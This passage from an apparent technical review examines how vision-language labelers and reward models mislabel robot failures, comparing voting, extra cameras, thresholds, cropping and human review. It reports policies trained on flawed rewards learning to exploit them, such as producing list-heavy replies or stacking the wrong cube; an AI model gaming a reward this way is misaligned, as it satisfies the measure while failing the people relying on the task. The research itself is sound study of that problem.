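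This result is encouraging for mixing families, because a VLM from another company differs from the policy's backbone by much more than a random seed, but later work found that errors also overlap between models from different companies, and more so as the models become more accurate. Eisenstein and colleagues mention ways of combining reward models that need less computation, such as averaging their weights, which other researchers tried next. Those methods varied only the fine-tuning, so the models still shared the pretraining that had hidden much of the overrating.

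### Why a vote adds so little

If no single labeler is good enough, several can be combined. Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the scores of five reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries. A larger reward model compared each pick with an ordinary output from the original model. Picks by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. Averaging five from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90.0%. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have missed the same errors as the others. A separate language model not trained on this data also preferred the summaries picked by models from different runs, but for assistant replies there was no significant difference between the same-run and different-run groups.

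Averaging didn't remove errors that all five reward models made. When the team trained a language model towards the average score, about half of its replies were lists, compared with roughly 8% of the replies in the human preference data. In another task, it learned to write short summaries that left out the numbers. Every reward model scored both kinds of output highly. Averaging Robometer and RoboReward-8B would probably have failed in the drawer task too, since both rewarded the wrong drawer.

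The gain was just as small in FailBench. A vote among the three best detectors scored 0.78, 0.02 more than the best one alone, at about three times the cost. On the assembly recordings, the vote scored 0.55, worse than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

Given these detectors' error rates, if their errors had been independent, a vote would have scored about 0.82 (treating balanced accuracy as ordinary accuracy), and all three would have been wrong together on fewer than 50 of the 2,197 attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues report 134 attempts that the three got wrong, which must mean all three at once, since each alone was wrong on several hundred. The vote was wrong on about 22% of the attempts. All three detectors were wrong on about 6%, and on the other 16% or so, two wrong detectors outvoted the one that was right.

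An invented example shows how overlapping errors affect a vote. Three labelers each accept 200 of 1,000 misperception failures and 950 of 1,000 successes. Some of the failures contain something that all three misread and therefore accept, such as a distractor of almost exactly the right colour. All their other mistakes are independent. The table gives the number of failures accepted, with the number per 100 accepted successes in brackets.

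| Failures that all three misread | One labeler | Two of three must accept | All three must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 (21.1) | 104 (10.5) | 8 (0.9) |
| 50 | 200 (21.1) | 114 (11.4) | 54 (6.3) |
| 150 | 200 (21.1) | 158 (16.0) | 150 (17.5) |
| **Successes accepted** | **950** | **993** | **857** |

If the labelers make errors independently, a majority vote removes roughly half of the false acceptances, but it removes only about a fifth if three-quarters of each labeler's false acceptances are shared. Each labeler is equally accurate in both cases, so testing them separately would not reveal the shared errors.

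Accepting an episode only if all three labelers accept it is stricter than a majority vote and rejects many more successes. When the labelers share no misreadings, or only 50, the stricter rule is still better, because the accepted data contains far fewer failures per success. When they share 150, it is worse, because it removes only 8 more failures but 135 more successes, which raises the proportion of failures in the accepted data.

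How much the lost successes matter also depends on the training method. In filtered imitation, the loss may be acceptable if the robot can easily collect more episodes. In reinforcement learning, a false rejection can teach the policy to avoid something that worked. The lost successes may also be concentrated in one kind of scene. If one labeler always rejects stacks in dim light, requiring unanimity will remove every dim scene from the training data.

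Eisenstein and colleagues tried something close to unanimity by using the lowest of the five scores instead of the average. With the largest reward models from different runs, this won 88.3% of comparisons, slightly less than averaging. With the smallest ones, it won 72.7% against 72.1% for averaging, so no rule worked best at every model size.

### Comparing candidates on the policy's own failures

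Average accuracy is a poor guide to which labeler suits a particular loop. Guardian, a detector built to spot robot failures, averaged 0.63 in FailBench, far below Gemini 3 Flash at 0.77. But on the source where half the failures involve the wrong object, Guardian scored 0.85 and Gemini 0.79. Guardian's developers created that source, and on sources it had no connection with, Guardian did worse than the model it was fine-tuned from, so its advantage probably came from familiarity with the data. Such familiarity would still be valuable in a loop where the robot, camera and objects rarely change, as long as the team tests for the advantage there.

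A low false acceptance rate isn't enough by itself, since a labeler can achieve one by rejecting nearly everything, as RoboFAC-7B does. A fair comparison has to consider successes as well as failures:

1. Take recent attempts by the current policy, with known outcomes and causes of failure, and set some aside for a final test.
2. Choose the candidates. They should include the policy's own backbone, a larger model from the same family, and strong models from at least two other families.
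3. Give every candidate the same attempts and the same images. If the labelers output probabilities, set each one's threshold so that they all accept the same share of successes, such as 90%. Otherwise the strictest labeler will look like the one with the best eyesight.
4. Compare how many misperception failures each candidate accepts, and then how many of the other failures.
5. Calculate what the accepted data would contain.
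6. Check the winner on the attempts set aside in step 1, because the best of several candidates usually owes part of its score to luck. Repeat the comparison when the policy changes.

This invented example compares three labelers that give only yes-or-no verdicts, using the same 1,000 attempts as the growth-rule example. Labeler A is the one from that example that accepts most misperception failures, and it comes from the policy's model family. Labelers B and C come from two other families.

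| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted, of 700 | 665 | 595 | 630 |
| Misperception failures accepted, of 100 | 80 | 25 | 80 |
| Other failures accepted, of 200 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Correct labels | 87.5% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| True successes in the accepted data | 88.1% | 91.5% | 87.5% |
| Misperception failures in the accepted data | 10.6% | 3.8% | 11.1% |

Labeler B is the better choice, although A is the most accurate. B wrongly rejects more successes and accepts more slipped grasps than A, but it catches three-quarters of the misperception failures, which A mostly accepts. If the acceptance rates stayed the same, the growth rule for filtered imitation would give a success rate of 97.9% after two rounds with B and 90.7% with A.

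Switching to C would be a mistake, even though it is exactly as accurate as B and also comes from another family. C accepts as many misperception failures as A does and fewer successes, so the team would pay for a second model and get slightly worse data. This could easily happen in practice, because unrelated models often make the same mistakes.

The choice depends as much on how the policy fails as on the labeler. Suppose only 20 of the 300 failures come from misperception and the other 280 are mostly slips. With the same acceptance rates, A lets through 30 failures and B lets through 47, so A gives cleaner data for a single round of training, with 95.7% true successes compared with 92.7% for B. In a second round, B's data would be cleaner, with 98.5% true successes compared with 97.9% for A, because A keeps accepting most of the remaining misperception failures. A team that plans to retrain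 once should choose A. A team that plans many rounds might prefer B, but it should measure the acceptance rates again after the first round.

A team can also require both A and B to accept. In the original comparison, between 560 and 595 successes would pass, along with at most 25 misperception failures and 10 other failures. Even in the worst case, 94.1% of the accepted data would be true successes, which is better than either labeler achieves alone. B would only have to judge the 755 attempts that A accepted, so adding it wouldn't double the labeling work. Pairing A with C is much less promising. At least 60 misperception failures would still pass, and in the worst case 86.9% of the accepted data would be true successes, slightly less than with A alone.

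## Giving the labeler evidence the policy does not have

A labeler from another model family still judges the same picture. If the rim of a tray hides the gap under a cube, any model given only that picture has to guess, and models tend to guess "success". Another camera or a force sensor can show whether the task succeeded, even if the labeler and the policy share a backbone. But new evidence doesn't help with every blind spot. An orange-red cube is the same colour from all sides, so a model that mistakes it for red will probably do so through any camera.

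### When a second view helps

The usual argument for combining two kinds of evidence comes from co-training, a method that Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced in 1998. They classified web pages with two models. One used the words on the page, the other used the words in links pointing to it, and each labeled new pages for the other to learn from. Their proof assumes that the two views are independent given the true label:

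$$P(x_1,x_2\mid y)=P(x_1\mid y)\,P(x_2\mid y).$$

$x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two views of an example, and $y$ is its true label. Under this condition, one model's mistakes act as random noise in the other's training labels. The noise slows learning but contains no pattern to copy. If some kind of page misleads both models, their mistakes do form a pattern, and each model learns it from the other's labels.

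A policy and a labeler that share a camera and a backbone have almost the same view, so they are far from independent. A second camera can help, but it can also have the same blind spot as the first. Guan and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B judge the 320 failures in which a cube was held above or below the tray's rim, using views from the low front camera and three others.

| Camera | Failures accepted, cube above the rim (of 160) | Failures accepted, cube below the rim (of 160) |
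|---|---|---|
| Low front | 0 | 148 |
| Oblique | 85 | 160 |
| Level side | 0 | 16 |
| Top-down | 0 | 0 |

The model accepted 148 of the 320 failures from the front camera, and it accepted all 148 from the oblique camera too. Requiring it to accept an attempt from both angles would therefore catch none of the failures it misses from the front. If its errors from the two cameras were independent over all 320 failures, it would have accepted only about 113 from both. Adding the side camera instead of the oblique one would leave at most 16 false acceptances.

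The top-down camera looks even better, but the gap under the cube isn't visible from above, and the gripper often covers the cube. The model may have rejected these images because they didn't show a finished placement. If so, it might also reject real successes when the gripper is still close to the cube. A team should test a new camera on successes as well as failures before relying on it.

### Safeguards during training

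Guan and colleagues also tested three safeguards in their training loop:

- **Second view.** When the VLM accepted the first image, it also judged an image from another camera, and the episode counted only if it accepted both. The team chose this camera beforehand using attempts with known outcomes. It had to let through as few as possible of the VLM's most troublesome failures while keeping at least 75% of successes.
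- **Grasp veto.** The loop rejected an episode if there were signs that the gripper was still holding the cube. The signal seems to have come from asking the VLM a separate question about the image, not from a sensor in the gripper.
- **Stricter threshold.** The team raised the probability of success that the VLM had to assign, until it accepted at most 5% of those troublesome failures in the earlier test.

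The table shows how often the robot truly succeeded after training. Perfect labels gave 97.0% in every setting.

| VLM, task and first camera | VLM alone | Second view | Grasp veto | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, stack, oblique | 85.6% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stack, oblique | 87.0% | 97.4% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, tray, oblique | 84.6% | 95.6% | 91.6% | 95.4% |
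| Qwen3-VL-8B, tray, front | 75.6% | 94.0% | 84.4% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, tray, oblique | 96.4% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stack, front | 95.2% | 94.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, stack, front | 91.4% | 93.8% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, tray, front | 95.6% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 94.6% |

With the second view, success was never more than 3.2 points below what perfect labels achieved. The view helped most where a cube behind the tray looked the same from the front camera as one inside it. The same VLM judged both images, so the improvement came from the added evidence, not a better model. However, the arm's scripted controller didn't use camera images, so the experiment shows that a second view can fix a labeler's blind spot but doesn't test a policy that shares that blind spot.

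The grasp veto helped in six settings but lost 20 points in another. It can help because some VLMs report that the gripper is holding the cube and still accept the episode. But if the VLM wrongly reports a grasp, the veto rejects a successful episode. A reading from the gripper itself would avoid that problem.

The safeguards failed the test the team had set in advance. In three settings, the VLM's scores separated successes well from the troublesome failures. There, the stricter threshold had to beat the VLM alone and do no worse than a method that kept the same number of top-scoring episodes. It raised success by 10.6 to 11.4 points over the VLM alone, but it kept exactly the same episodes as that method, so the second comparison was meaningless. In three other settings, the scores separated them poorly, and the second view had to beat the stricter threshold. It didn't meet the team's standard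 in any of them. It came closest with Qwen3-VL-8B judging the tray from the front, where it did 4.8 points better than the threshold, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 10.2.

So there is good evidence that a second view beats the VLM alone, but not that it generally beats a stricter threshold. The second view does look safer, since its worst result was 93.8% and the threshold's was 72.8%. It also makes sense to ask about each view separately, as this team did, because a model that receives all the views at once may ignore the one that shows the failure, as happened with the grapes in FailBench.

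### Cropping to the decisive region

A team can also try to extract more information from the images it already has. Navasardyan and colleagues gave a VLM four frames and the instruction, and had it draw a rectangle around the part of the scene needed to judge the outcome. A detector then judged the recording cropped to that rectangle, though images from moving cameras were left uncropped. With Gemini 3 Flash as both the VLM and the detector, average balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

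Cropping helped most where the camera showed a wide scene and the important object was small. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points on one simulated source and by 7 points on a set of real recordings. It fell by 4.5 points on a set of bin-picking recordings and by 4 points on the source in which half the failures involve the wrong object. Those two sources have only 80 and 100 recordings, so the losses could be due to chance. On the assembly recordings, the hardest in the benchmark, accuracy rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

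Cropping is risky when the robot may have moved the wrong object. In the red cube example, a rectangle around the blue block would contain the orange-red cube on top of it but might leave out the real red cube, still on the table. The labeler could spot the mistake much more easily if it saw both cubes. A VLM also draws the rectangle, and it may choose the wrong object to draw it around.

Cropping seems to help mainly by removing distractions. In a test with Gemini drawing the rectangles and Gemma-4-31B judging, blacking out everything outside them raised average accuracy from 0.768 to 0.784. Cropping reached 0.787, but enlarging the crop to the original size reached only 0.774. If lack of detail were the main problem, enlarging should have helped more.

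### Force, touch, gripper width and weight

Some outcomes are barely visible in an image. The width of a closed gripper can show whether it is holding something, a force sensor in the wrist can detect a part reaching the end of its hole, and a scale under a bowl can register whether the food arrived. These signals don't pass through a VLM's vision encoder, so their errors are unlikely to coincide with a policy's visual mistakes, even if the policy also receives some of the signals, as many policies do with the robot's joint and gripper positions.

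Their weakness is that they rarely identify an object. Two cubes of the same size and weight produce the same gripper readings, whatever their colour. A team that chooses its own practice objects could solve this by making the near-red cube heavier and weighing the finished stack.

FailBench can't show how much such signals improve success labels. Four of its 14 sources include force or audio recordings, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the detectors only images and instructions. They suggest adding the other signals to find out how much of the difficulty comes from relying on vision. Until someone does that, a team would have to measure the benefit on its own robot by comparing the labeler's false acceptances with and without the sensor.

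### Putting the other objects back

A simulator records exactly which object is which. Luo and colleagues used this to correct the Robometer reward model without any outcome labels:

1. After each attempt, the simulator restores the scene at each of the eight moments that Robometer will judge.
2. It returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position. The robot and the named objects stay where they were.
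3. It renders the eight images again, and Robometer scores them with the original instruction.

If the robot stacked the near-red cube, the new images show that cube back on the table and nothing on the block. Before training, the average score of these wrong stacks fell from 0.67 to 0.01, while correct stacks kept their average of 0.55. Robometer still couldn't reliably distinguish the two reds, but with the new images it didn't need to in order to give the wrong stacks low scores.

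In the arrangement where ordinary Robometer training had raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, three runs with the new images ended with no wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. In the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the simulator's own measure of completion. On a physical arm, wrong-object failures made up 10.8% of trials after training with the new images, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training, while success was about the same.

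The benefit came from moving the objects back. When the team rendered the images again without moving them, wrong-object failures still increased in both tasks. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre, also failed. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes in the drawer task, the robot had also nudged another drawer. Training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts.

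The method works only in simulation, and the simulator must be given the object the instruction refers to. If a VLM chose that object, it could pick the near-red cube and repeat the original mistake. A team that can write the success condition as code doesn't need the method, since the simulator can supply the label directly.

### Asking the same model differently

Changing the threshold or the prompt is much cheaper than adding a camera. In *VLAW*, the labeler accepts an episode only if it assigns "yes" a probability above 0.8. *VLAW* compares this rule with the labeler's direct yes-or-no answers on 40 hand-labeled episodes. When answering directly, the labeler accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures, so only 65% of the accepted episodes were real successes, not much more than the 55% among all 40 episodes. The threshold substantially reduced false acceptances, though 18 failures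 are too few for a precise estimate.

A threshold works only if the labeler is less confident about failures than about successes. If $p$ is the labeler's probability of success and $t$ is the threshold, what matters is the ratio

$$\frac{P(p>t\mid\text{failure of a given type})}{P(p>t\mid\text{success})}.$$

When the labeling model mistakes the orange-red cube for the red one, it gives the incorrect stack about the same probability of success as a correct one. These failures and the true successes then pass any threshold at similar rates, so a stricter threshold discards successes as fast as failures. If the policy's backbone makes the same confident mistake, the threshold leaves the shared error in the data.

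A team can check this in advance by comparing the scores of successes with those of each failure type. In the three settings where Guan and colleagues found good separation, a random success outscored a random troublesome failure at least 97% of the time, and the threshold worked as well as a second camera. For Qwen3-VL-8B judging the tray from the front, the figure was 48.5%, no better than chance. The threshold still raised final success there, perhaps because few failures received the highest scores, but the second camera raised it more. When the same VLM judged stacks from the front, the threshold had to be so high that it kept only about a third of successes in the earlier test. Training with that threshold reached 72.8% success, compared with 91.4% for the VLM alone.

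Another idea is to score each episode under two instructions, one naming the correct object and one the wrong object, and subtract the second score from the first. Luo and colleagues found that this made Robometer worse. Attempts that correctly opened the middle drawer scored 0.68 for "open the middle drawer" and 0.75 for "open the top drawer", so subtracting gave them a negative score. Attempts that opened the top drawer scored about 0.6 under both instructions.

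Gumbsch and colleagues instead improve the prompt automatically, with a method called Demo2Reward. It needs 3 to 10 demonstrations and cuts each one off at every possible point, which gives many unfinished attempts and a few finished ones. A second VLM studies the labeler's mistakes on these clips and suggests a new instruction, which the method keeps if it improves

$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted}.$$

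The small weight makes avoiding false acceptances far more important than keeping successes. In a can pick-and-place task, false acceptances fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of successes accepted also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. These figures come from the clips used to tune the prompt, so they probably overstate the improvement. When a real robot was trained to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 episodes was 20 percentage points higher than with the original prompt and similar to the rate with a hand-written success check.

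Demo2Reward mainly fixes labelers that declare success too early. Every failure it learns from is an unfinished part of a successful demonstration, so none show a robot finishing the task with the wrong object. Tuning can also build the labeler's misreadings into the prompt. One tuned instruction described a blue stick as red because the labeler saw it as red when the gripper was near. This improved the labels on the demonstrations, but it could cause labeling errors if a red stick were also on the table. Adding the policy's own wrong-object failures to the tuning clips would be an obvious improvement.

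To keep the labeler from assuming that the robot did what it was told, D&A, a method by Memmel and colleagues, describes a video before judging it. In the task where the policy kept picking up an ice cream cone instead of fruit, training with D&A's scores raised success from 10% to 100% in about 90 minutes, while training with TOPReward's scores left it at 5%. Some of the difference may come from the models, because D&A used Gemini 3 Flash and TOPReward used a smaller Qwen model. On a separate set of 54 recordings, D&A scored 0.67 at ranking attempts, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.44 for asking a single direct question. The advantage was smaller with GPT-6 Astra.

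Describing the episode before judging it can't correct what the model sees. If the model mistakes the orange-red cube for the red one, it will write that the robot stacked the red cube, and the second step will accept the episode. Listing every object beforehand may help when both cubes are on the table, because the model then needs different names for them. Memmel and colleagues note that precise positions and distances are hard to put into words, so the method is poorly suited to catching a peg that stops just short of its hole.

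### Where to spend human labels

The right measure depends on why the labeler accepts the failure.

| Measure | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second camera | Outcomes hidden from the first camera | A wrong object that looks right from every angle |
| Asking whether the gripper still holds the object | Objects the robot never released | Bad placements after release; grasps the model misreads |
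| Cropping | Small details in a wide scene | Outcomes the image doesn't show; wrong objects, if the right one is outside the crop |
| Force, touch, gripper width or weight | Empty grasps, parts not fully inserted, missing contents | Wrong objects of the same size and weight |
| Putting unnamed objects back in simulation | Wrong-object failures | The right object in the wrong place, if the model misjudges the placement |
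| Stricter threshold | Failures the model is unsure about | Confident misreadings |
| Prompt tuned on demonstrations | Success declared too early | Failures unlike the tuning examples |
| Describing before judging | Success assumed because of the instruction | Objects the model misidentifies; fine differences in position |

On a real robot, confident wrong-object errors are the hardest to catch with these measures, so looking for them is a good use of a person's time. In filtered imitation, the person should review accepted episodes, because rejected ones never reach the policy. It also helps to focus on scenes the labeler is likely to misread.

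In the earlier example, the labeler accepts 755 of 1,000 attempts, including 90 failures. Suppose the 80 accepted misperception failures all come from scenes with a near-red cube, and the labeler accepts 175 episodes from those scenes. A person has time to check 100 episodes and corrects any wrong labels.

| Episodes the person checks | Accepted failures found, on average | True successes in the training data |
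|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.1% |
| 100 random attempts | 9 | 89.2% |
| 100 random accepted episodes | 12 | 89.5% |
| 100 accepted episodes with a near-red cube | 46 | 93.8% |

Checking all 175 accepted episodes with a near-red cube would raise the share of true successes to 98.5%. The team should find these episodes using its own record of what was on the table, since the labeler may list the near-red cube as red. It should also check a few accepted episodes at random.

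The labels can also train a second classifier to correct the labeler in later rounds. In the drawer task, Luo and colleagues trained such a classifier on true outcomes from the simulator and used it as the reward for a partly trained policy. Success rose by 15.9 points, and wrong-object failures fell by 1.1 points. With Robometer as the reward, success rose by 8.4 points, but wrong-object failures also rose, by 3.8 points. On a real robot, people would have to judge the outcomes. They should do this at the table before resetting the scene, because a person watching the recording can also miss a failure that the labeler can't see in it.
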